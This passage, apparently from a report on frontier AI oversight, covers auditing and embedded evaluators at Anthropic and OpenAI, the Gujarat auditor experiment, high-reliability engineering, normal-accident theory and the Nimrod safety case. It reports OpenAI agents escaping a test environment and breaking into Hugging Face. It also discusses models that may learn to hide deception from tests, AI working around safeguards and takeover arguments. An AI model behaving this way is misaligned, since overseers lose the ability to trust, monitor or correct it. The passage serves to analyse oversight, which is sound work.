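Miles Brundage, one of the two authors from OpenAI, later led the company's AGI readiness team. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In its founding proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing more information cannot solve the problem alone, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Some of the co-authors work at organisations that evaluate AI models and could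 gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but these co-authors also know from their work how little access evaluators usually get.

The 2021 paper focused on AI systems at or near deployment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including internal deployment, information security and how it makes safety decisions. An auditor who tests only the model may miss the main danger. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request in testing even though dozens of employees could copy its weights and remove the refusals.

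Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. A developer that changed its model a week after the audit could not keep citing the result as if it still applied.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how much confidence an audit can give. The levels range from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification.

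| Level | Access | What the audit can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Whether claims about a particular system hold up | Whether the company left something out, and risks elsewhere in the company |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader judgement of risk across the company | Whether the company deceived the auditor |
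| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with few assumptions taken on trust | A well-founded judgement of the company as a whole | Serious deception, which is harder to hide but still possible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous access that would expose an attempt to deceive | That no deception large enough to matter took place | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they consider the best practice of early 2026, as the starting point for all frontier developers. They want the developers with the most advanced models to reach AAL-2 soon. They do not think anyone can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

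According to people who favour auditing, no audit available in 2026 could rule out that a developer had deceived its auditor. If justified trust required ruling that out, no developer could earn it. But people need more confidence when the possible harm is greater, so an AAL-1 audit might be enough for a modest system and much too weak for one that might cause a catastrophe.

The history of METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI agents, shows how recently even AAL-1 became possible. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots, with no formal commitment to give it access. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on its own models. Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR still warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that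 tried to game the review.

For a later report, METR could read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers.

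### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In the past, third-party evaluators, who test models or check a developer's practices from outside, often received a model only when it was finished and close to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Testing the model alone also cannot show whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use the model, or how the company responds when the monitoring finds something. Apollo Research wants embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff.

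By October 2026 Anthropic had gone furthest toward outside verification. Reuters reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators at the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can insist on redactions. METR is at the top tier, which comes with similar publication rights and employee-like access.

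Anthropic said in a blog post that it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them as long as it does not reveal what they cover. This protects readers in a way ordinary confidentiality does not, because if Anthropic removed the main evidence for an unfavourable conclusion, METR could tell readers that the redaction was unjustified, and they could trust the company's account less.

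These terms resulted from bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Companies and evaluators tend to fight over the same documents, since how a company trains a model may be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence of what could go wrong.

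METR has since shown that its findings can be awkward for a developer. In early November it published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concern about how close leading companies were to AI that builds more powerful AI without human involvement, and some in the field called for new regulation.

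### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations that it calls embedded assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
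| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | A continuing collaboration, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. With these, an assessor could find out when an unwanted behavior appeared in a model and what the training rewarded at the time, which nobody could learn from the finished model alone.

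OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not settled its scope. OpenAI and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, plan to follow their first six weeks of work with about eight more in early 2027. Transluce would then have access to more models and could learn how test results affect release decisions.

Apollo Research will publish two reports. Under the rules for these reports, which Zvi quotes, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to discuss the limits of its work an essential part of the pilot.

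Conversations with employees come under a stricter rule. If an engineer mentions that the team switched off a monitoring system for a weekend, Apollo Research can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or there is independent proof, perhaps in the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over whether evidence that might exist only in an employee's memory can be published.

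Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out different terms. Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI reads the report before release and can request redactions. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. An unredacted version of the report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a warning about an internal model, but the public would not learn of the warning from Transluce's report.

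OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Software companies often ask security researchers for the same delay, because publishing a flaw straight away could help attackers. But if the model is already on sale, customers keep relying on it without knowing about the problem.

### Altman's pledge and the pilot

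Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. This is more persuasive than the same complaint from a critic, because Transluce had strong reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She also thought that only two of the four could speak to employees. Apollo Research may hold substantive conversations only with people OpenAI has approved, and its assessors must bring OpenAI in first if anyone else approaches them. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out what an investigator has missed. An employee who doubts a safety decision may be the person assessors most need to meet and the least willing to ask the company for permission.

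Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made a similar objection. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to Zvi, they think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to, and that the company has retreated from Altman's commitment. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Dismissed employees may resent their former employer, but most of what these researchers object to is in the published terms.

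Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called METR's assignment extremely narrow. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the assignment was narrower than METR's own proposal for a broad survey of misbehaviour. Zvi's most serious criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. Brundage and colleagues consider this check one of an auditor's main tasks. Even if all four assessors reported good results, outsiders would still have to take OpenAI's word that it keeps its commitments.

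Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that OpenAI dictates different terms to each assessor. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, which the article discloses. It also notes how little time outsiders had after the Hugging Face incident, when two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI in total. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

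OpenAI responds that nobody has yet agreed on standards for embedded evaluation. The company told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most to the safety claims under review. OpenAI also says it must balance access against security and confidentiality.

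The concern about security is reasonable. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes that no sensitive information leaked, but a developer might still hesitate to give outsiders sensitive material. This is a good reason for OpenAI to make assessors work on its premises and equipment, but a weaker reason for it to decide which employees they may interview.

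The pilot looks like progress when considered apart from the pledge. No law forced OpenAI to admit assessors, although the company says their work supports its commitments under the voluntary White House accord. The assessors can see more than outsiders usually could and can discuss the limits of their work in public. But Altman promised employee-like access, and OpenAI had not provided it by December.

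### When the audited company chooses the auditor

Both companies picked their own evaluators. OpenAI also reviews each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Zvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work.

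Refusing payment removes only one source of pressure. An evaluator also needs access, which the developer controls. Transluce hopes to return in 2027 on broader terms that the two sides have not finalised, and it could lose that chance if its first report upsets OpenAI. Its staff may well ignore that risk, but outsiders can't know whether they do.

The best evidence of what such pressure can do comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied them in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

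The economists worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of the factories, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The regulator's scheme assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated some of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings proved accurate.

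The other factories went on choosing and paying their auditors. Independent measurements let the economists compare what auditors reported with what factories actually emitted.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories broke the legal limit for particulate matter (fine airborne particles), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the reported readings clustered just below the limit. Of every 100 factories, 93 received a clean report but at most 41 deserved one, so at least 56 per cent of the clean reports were false. A regulator that ignored the reports would have expected 59 per cent of factories to break the limit, so the audits gave it almost no information, as with the self-reports of careful and careless developers.

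Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked for factories in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which faced the harshest penalties if the regulator learned the truth.

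### How far the Gujarat result carries over

The experiment gives good reason to worry about auditors who depend on the companies they audit. It also shows that better audits can change how companies behave, which matters more than the accuracy of the reports. But the economists introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. Each may have helped, and the experiment can't show how much random assignment contributed by itself.

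Catching a dishonest auditor was also much easier in Gujarat than it would be at an AI company. A technician could return to the same chimney and measure it again. But two competent, honest evaluators might study the same model and disagree about whether it tends to deceive people. No law sets a limit for deception, as one does for particulate matter, and a regulator that learned of a problem might have no power to act. Some of the benefit seen in Gujarat would probably disappear.

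AI evaluators also differ from Gujarat's auditors, which were businesses that sold a routine service and could easily be replaced if they caused trouble. METR and Transluce are nonprofits whose influence depends on a reputation for independence, and METR secured around $71 million in funding commitments in six months of 2026. They may therefore resist pressure better. But there are far fewer AI evaluators, and they specialise. Assigning one of four to a developer at random would sometimes send an expert in model internals to review a biosecurity programme.

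Repeat checks would be easier to copy. A second evaluator could redo a small part of the first one's work, with the same access, and publish any disagreement. Developers could also pay into a common fund, and another body could choose the evaluator and agree the terms. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar measures: disclosure of evaluators' financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has supervised American financial auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

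OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for waiting periods. These address part of the problem, but OpenAI still chooses the assessors and decides whether to grant their requests for more access.

Technology can reduce the need for developers and outside evaluators to trust each other. A developer that knows the test questions could train its model to answer them, and an evaluator with a copy of the model could leak it. Avin and colleagues suggested using cryptographic methods that let two parties compute a result without showing each other their data. MINT Lab describes a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute, and quotes Google DeepMind researchers who say Google cannot see an evaluator's prompts. These methods work well for tests with fixed questions but are less useful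 for finding out whether a safety team felt able to object to a launch.

### What outside assessment cannot replace

Developers regard outside assessment as an addition to their own safety work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that third-party assessments "confirm or provide additional evidence" for its safety claims and guard against blind spots. A year later, OpenAI said its embedded assessments complement its safety cases.

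Outside evaluators can't take over developers' safety work. Six people from Apollo Research cannot make the many decisions about training data, rewards and monitoring that determine how a model behaves. Transluce agrees that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of transparency and oversight. If companies cut their own safety teams because outsiders were now checking, safety could well get worse.

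Few supporters of auditing would dispute any of this. They disagree with developers about whose conclusion should count when an evaluator and a company reach different ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have granted evaluators rights of access and publication, but each company still decides whether to release a model. Avin and colleagues' condition that failure must have consequences therefore depends on customers, investors or a government reacting to what evaluators publish, unless a law requires the audit and attaches a penalty.

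Independence also doesn't help with questions that nobody knows how to answer. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, said afterwards that people lack good ways to understand or oversee what many AI agents working together are doing and what they are aiming at. According to Mother Jones, he found that the AI agents used for the analysis often left out key details or were wrong and overconfident. An evaluator with complete access and no ties to OpenAI would have faced the same difficulty.

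## The case that engineering practice cannot vouch for much more capable systems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks people understand AI too poorly for the comparison with aviation to hold. His *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (February 2026) was partly a reply to Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who wanted AI developers to adopt the safety practices of other fields. Byrnes argues that those practices depend on knowledge nobody has about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match very capable people at almost any kind of work.

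### What engineers know before they rely on a machine

Byrnes worked for several years at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He describes what they needed to know, though he doesn't claim to be an expert in their work.

The engineers began with a specification. A sensor might have to report a measurement every few milliseconds, with errors below a stated limit, across a known range of temperatures and vibrations. They also needed to understand how the parts behaved, so they used models based on each component's tolerances to predict how the whole device would perform and what would happen when a part failed.

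Finally, they ran tests that matched the conditions of use and compared the measurements with the models' predictions. Even if a device survived a vibration test, the engineers would know that they had misunderstood something if it shook at a frequency that no model had predicted. Byrnes adds that all this requires careful staff and an organisation that studies its near misses, as high-reliability researchers also emphasise.

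The Parker team could not test its instrument inside the Sun's atmosphere, yet the instrument worked there the first time. Heat and radiation tests on Earth were useful because the engineers understood the instrument well enough to predict how it would behave elsewhere.

### An AI that founds a company

Byrnes then imagines giving an AGI the job that Jeff Bezos did at Amazon. When Bezos founded the company in 1994, nobody could have written him instructions for running a modern cloud-computing business, because nobody had thought of one. Much of the value of an AGI doing similar work would come from tasks that its developers had not imagined and so could not specify in advance. It would also make decisions too quickly for people to check.

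A developer might instead specify what the AGI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes thinks this fails too. If the AGI follows only the letter of the prohibitions, it will find loopholes. If it follows their spirit, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as a 300-page list. This second point seems to overlook that a long list can tell a well-meaning system what its developers count as bad, just as laws guide well-meaning people. But the list would not solve the problem Byrnes cares about most, which is making the system well-meaning.

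He also doubts that tests could match the conditions of use. Developers can safely test an AGI only in a confined setting, but he expects that millions of AGIs will eventually work together, invent technologies and change the world around them.

Byrnes still hopes engineers will apply high-reliability methods to AGI. He calls these methods the "bare minimum" for getting a system to work the first time in a very new situation. A specification for an AGI would presumably describe its motives or disposition rather than its actions. He says he doesn't know how to write or test such a specification, and he thinks AI companies lack the culture and the time for this work.

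Byrnes's argument applies less to a developer's next model, because he expects AGI to be a different kind of system from the large language models behind today's chatbots. A developer could therefore deserve trust with several generations of chatbots without having shown that it can handle AGI.

### The steps that AI developers struggle to complete

Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, had already reached a similar diagnosis. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) divides the process that makes an aircraft system safe into eight steps. The table applies their reasoning to a general-purpose AI model.

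| Step | Example from an autopilot | Difficulty with a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | The aircraft, weather, sensors and trained pilots | The developer does not know where customers will use the model |
| 2. State what the system must do | Hold altitude within a set range | Each customer wants something different |
| 3. Identify hazards | The nose pitches down without a command | Hazards depend on the use |
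| 4. Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | These depend on the hazards |
| 5. Check that the requirements cover the hazards | Consider what happens if a fire-suppression system fails | Nobody has a full list of hazards |
| 6. Specify how the system works | A written design | The model learns its behaviour in training |
| 7. Verify the finished system | Code review, analysis and testing | Tests from outside give little confidence |
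| 8. Argue that the whole is safe | An assurance case | The argument inherits every earlier gap |

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure at step 7. The accidents trace back to step 5, often with mistakes in earlier steps. In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. AI developers therefore face trouble with step 7, which aviation has mastered, as well as with the steps that are still hard in aviation.

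More testing will not close the gap. Critical systems may need a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that achieving such rates requires different development methods. They think AI testing lacks a theory that connects what testers measure to what users need to know.

They also warn that people who work on AI assurance could address the wrong risks or fail to explain their claims to the public. They think the safety commitments that governments and companies made in Seoul in 2024 focused too much on malicious users of hypothetical future systems. Ordinary errors can become intolerable when millions of people rely on the same model.

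### Risk without a history of failures

A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer considers the problem from the perspective of oil refining in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, though the engineer writes in a personal capacity.

Refinery engineers rank each hazard by its severity and annual probability. The highest risk they routinely accept from one source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a single death. They can estimate these probabilities from decades of data on equipment failures and detailed models of what causes them, whereas AI developers have only benchmarks to work from.

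The engineer takes the probability of the worst case, human extinction, from a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose median answer was 5 or 10 per cent depending on how the question was worded. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton resolved to quit if the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere exceeded 3 in a million. The lower survey figure is about 17,000 times that limit.

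This comparison is weak, as the engineer partly concedes, because the survey asked about a whole field rather than one project in one year, and the answers were opinions. A stronger complaint is about missing risk estimates. Mature industries tell decision-makers how much risk remains after all the safeguards, and the engineer knows of no major AI developer that has published such an estimate. Without one, nobody can say whether the chance of harm is low enough for the benefits to justify a release.

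The engineer also worries about hidden failures. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not discover a flat spare until an emergency. Refineries have hidden failures too, such as stuck valves, but valves can't learn to pass inspections as a model might. If a developer finds that a model deceives people in a test and trains it until it passes, the training may have removed the deception or taught the model to hide it.

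### Normal accidents

In 1979, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal* (2001), attributes the accident to four failures, one of them in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures, but together the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

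Perrow had developed a general theory from this case in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. It concerns systems that have both complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. Tight coupling means that one failure quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to intervene.

A dam has tight coupling but simple interactions, so engineers can understand how it fails even if they cannot stop the water. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, since someone can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant has complex interactions and tight coupling. Perrow argues that small failures in such a system will sooner or later combine in a way that defeats its safeguards. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, although they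 may be rare.

The two features also require conflicting kinds of management. Tightly coupled systems need central control because someone must respond at once, while systems with complex interactions need local control because only the people closest to the problem may understand it. High-reliability organisations defer to expertise, which helps with complexity but not with the need for central control.

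Perrow concluded that society should redesign, scale back or abandon some dangerous systems. But he classed the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as avoidable, because people made large mistakes. On his account, good practice can prevent most accidents but not the last few, and that limit matters most when one accident could be catastrophic.

### The test case of nuclear weapons

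High-reliability theorists are more hopeful. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in a passage reproduced in *High reliability organizations* (2019), summarises their view that well-designed and well-managed organisations can compensate for human weaknesses. He then tested both theories against the American nuclear arsenal. The arsenal looked like a favourable case for high-reliability theory because its staff were highly disciplined and its safety record seemed excellent.

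Sagan's *The limits of safety* (1993) drew on formerly classified archives and found a history of close calls. His summary for a 1995 conference, *Limits of safety*, gave three reasons safety had limits. Backup devices often introduced hidden ways for several safeguards to fail together. Tight coupling spread failures quickly. People protected their own interests, which made it harder to learn from accidents.

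A false alarm in 1961 illustrates the first reason. The headquarters of America's nuclear bombers lost contact with its early-warning centres when a relay station in Colorado failed. It had several supposedly independent lines to the centres, but they all ran through that station. An attack seemed to be one of the few possible explanations for the loss of contact, so crews started their engines.

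Perrow thinks Sagan's evidence of close calls with nuclear weapons counts against high-reliability theory. Yet none of them led to an accidental nuclear explosion, which an optimist could count as a success. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's own judgment that the military had done better than anyone should reasonably have expected. High-reliability theory and Perrow's normal accident theory both predict that catastrophes will be rare, so several decades without one do not show which is right.

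Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) take a third position in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They consider high-reliability research of limited use for complex, high-risk systems, but they do not share Perrow's pessimism. They recommend analysing and designing the whole system for safety, including the organisation that runs it.

### Whether AI development has both features

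AI development already has much of the complexity that Perrow describes. People understand frontier models poorly and have to infer what is happening inside them from indirect evidence. Copies of a model share its flaws, so one fault can appear in thousands of places at once. Developers also use AI to monitor AI, and the monitor may have the same blind spots as the system it watches.

Coupling varies more. Drafting a letter with a chatbot is loosely coupled, because the user can read the draft before sending it. Training is fairly loosely coupled too, because a developer can pause a run and return to an earlier version of the model. But an agent that acts without asking anyone can do a great deal within the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows itself for raising an alert. Bloomfield and Rushby identify the distribution of updates as another source of tight coupling. In 2024 a faulty update from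 the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers around the world within hours.

AI therefore comes closer to Perrow's dangerous category as companies remove the points where a person could step in. Companies have more control over this than over the complexity of their models. They could add delays, separate systems from one another and keep people in charge of important actions, though all of these would make the systems slower or less useful. Perrow also gives a reason to be cautious about his theory. The year 2000 computer bug caused many small failures, but these stayed isolated because the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

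### No second chance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can test an AI only while it is too weak or too confined to overpower humanity, but safety depends on how it behaves once it could succeed. If developers misjudge that behavior, the first failure may leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

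Aviation has always been able to learn from its failures. When engine faults appeared on Boeing 777s in service, each aircraft landed on its remaining engine, and the FAA strengthened its tests. Even after a crash, investigators can study the wreckage. Nuclear weapons have also allowed some learning. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air the day after one crashed in Greenland in 1968 with four nuclear bombs aboard.

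Moving forward in small steps may not solve the problem. Byrnes asks us to suppose that a bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as large, then one a fifth as large, would not make the full-sized bomb safe.

However, trust can be possible even with only one chance. The Parker instrument had one chance, and the Manhattan Project's physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn. So Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires that nobody understands AI well enough to make a comparable prediction, and that the decisive failure comes before smaller ones have taught developers enough. The Hugging Face incident was a serious failure that people survived and studied, and OpenAI changed its monitoring afterwards. Such lessons will help with a much stronger system only if it fails in similar ways.

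### Narrow tasks, limits and the lack of an alternative

Several commenters on Byrnes's essay thought he had chosen the wrong standard. One argued that engineers should aim for high reliability on narrow tasks, perhaps 99.99 per cent, just as vehicle engineers can make a car safe without solving every problem that cars cause for society. Another suggested AI that proves mathematical theorems, since people could verify its work and it would be valuable even if it could do little else.

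Byrnes replied that a system that is reliable in one setting may fail in others. A car might work 99.99 per cent of the time on a warm, dry indoor track and fail in cold rain. Small error rates also add up. If an agent takes 10,000 steps, each with an independent 99.99 per cent chance of success, it has about a 37 per cent chance of completing them all correctly. The case for narrow tasks is sound as long as the tasks stay narrow. Byrnes doubts that they will, because companies could earn much more from AI that runs a business unaided.

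Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that engineers manage a system nobody fully understands by defining a safe region of operation and building a simple, well-tested guard to keep the system inside it. Operators can protect a nuclear reactor by monitoring a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, without tracking every detail of the core. This approach works best when checking an action is easier than choosing it. For example, a bank could let an AI propose payments and use ordinary software to block any above a fixed sum.

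A limit that makes an accident impossible is a better argument for safety than an estimate that the accident is very unlikely. Bloomfield and Rushby note, for example, that a civil reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. Similarly, an AI with no means of reaching a power station's controls cannot shut the station down, whatever it is trying to do.

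But a capable AI might look for ways around its safeguards, as a reactor never does with its pressure sensor. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment before they broke into Hugging Face. Engineers can rely on limits without knowing what an AI will do only if the limits hold when the AI works against them, and if they can recognise danger by watching the AI from outside. The former ExxonMobil engineer thinks restricting a new AI's contact with the world would be wise but doubts that this would lower the risk from a hostile superintelligence by several orders of magnitude.

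Supporters of borrowed methods can also ask what the critics would use instead. Byrnes has no better method and wants developers to learn how to apply these. If someone is going to build the more capable system anyway, imperfect engineering is clearly better than none. The former ExxonMobil engineer favours an international agreement not to build it until people know how to do so safely. The engineer notes that mature industries do not begin an operation unless they can guarantee its safety at the required level of confidence.

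The lack of an alternative is therefore a good reason to use the methods, but it does not show that their results deserve trust. To justify allowing developers to deploy a much more capable system, supporters of the methods must also assume at least one of the following: that people will understand such systems well enough to predict their behaviour, that limits on the systems will hold, or that developers will confine them to tasks people can check. Critics must assume that none of these will be true by the time developers want to deploy the system. They do not have to show that catastrophe is likely, because the harm would be so great that even a small chance of it could be too high.

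## The case that safety procedures can win trust without reducing risk

Anyone can check whether a frontier developer has a safety policy, a system card and a team of testers, but nobody can directly observe how likely its next model is to cause a disaster. If customers, investors and regulators reward a company for seeming trustworthy, it will tend to produce more of what they can see. They may then trust it more and act on that trust without justification, because the risk has stayed about the same.

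Safety procedures can win trust without reducing risk even when everyone involved is honest. People who write a risk assessment usually believe they are reducing risk, and their managers may take the finished document as proof that somebody has dealt with the problem. Outside verification doesn't necessarily help, because an auditor may check only that the company followed its procedures.

### The Nimrod safety case

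On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In his summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces, he concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The manufacturers had created the danger through the original design of about 1969 and changes in about 1979 and 1989.

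The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards marked "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and the fire hazard that proved fatal had both labels. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how much work remained unfinished. The Ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. An outsider would have seen a completed safety case with an independent reviewer, which is roughly what advocates of AI safety cases ask for.

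Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believed this had little reason to search for hazards, and the safety case became paperwork. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he added that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the safety case and very few people there knew it existed. He thought military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. If so, safety procedures kept for display can increase risk as well as fail to reduce it.

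Auditors had not corrected this, because they tended to examine the process rather than the substance. Haddon-Cave pointed out that a former railway inspector had already made the same complaint to an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that railway auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. He wanted the Ministry to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer, and to give maintenance and flight crews a major part in writing them. He also proposed calling them "Risk Cases" to remind people that their purpose was to manage risk rather than assume safety. Haddon-Cave noted in *Nimrod Review* (2009) that the Ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

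His advice to bring safety-case work in-house is easy to misapply to AI. He wanted to move that work from industry, including the manufacturer, to the armed services and their regulator. A frontier developer that writes its own safety case is in the position of the manufacturer, BAE Systems, although it also operates the model, as the RAF operated the Nimrod.

There is no comparable finding about an AI safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found "important gaps and shortcomings" in Google DeepMind's case on scheming. But the reviewers attributed these to the state of the field, and the case at least had critical readers.

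### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

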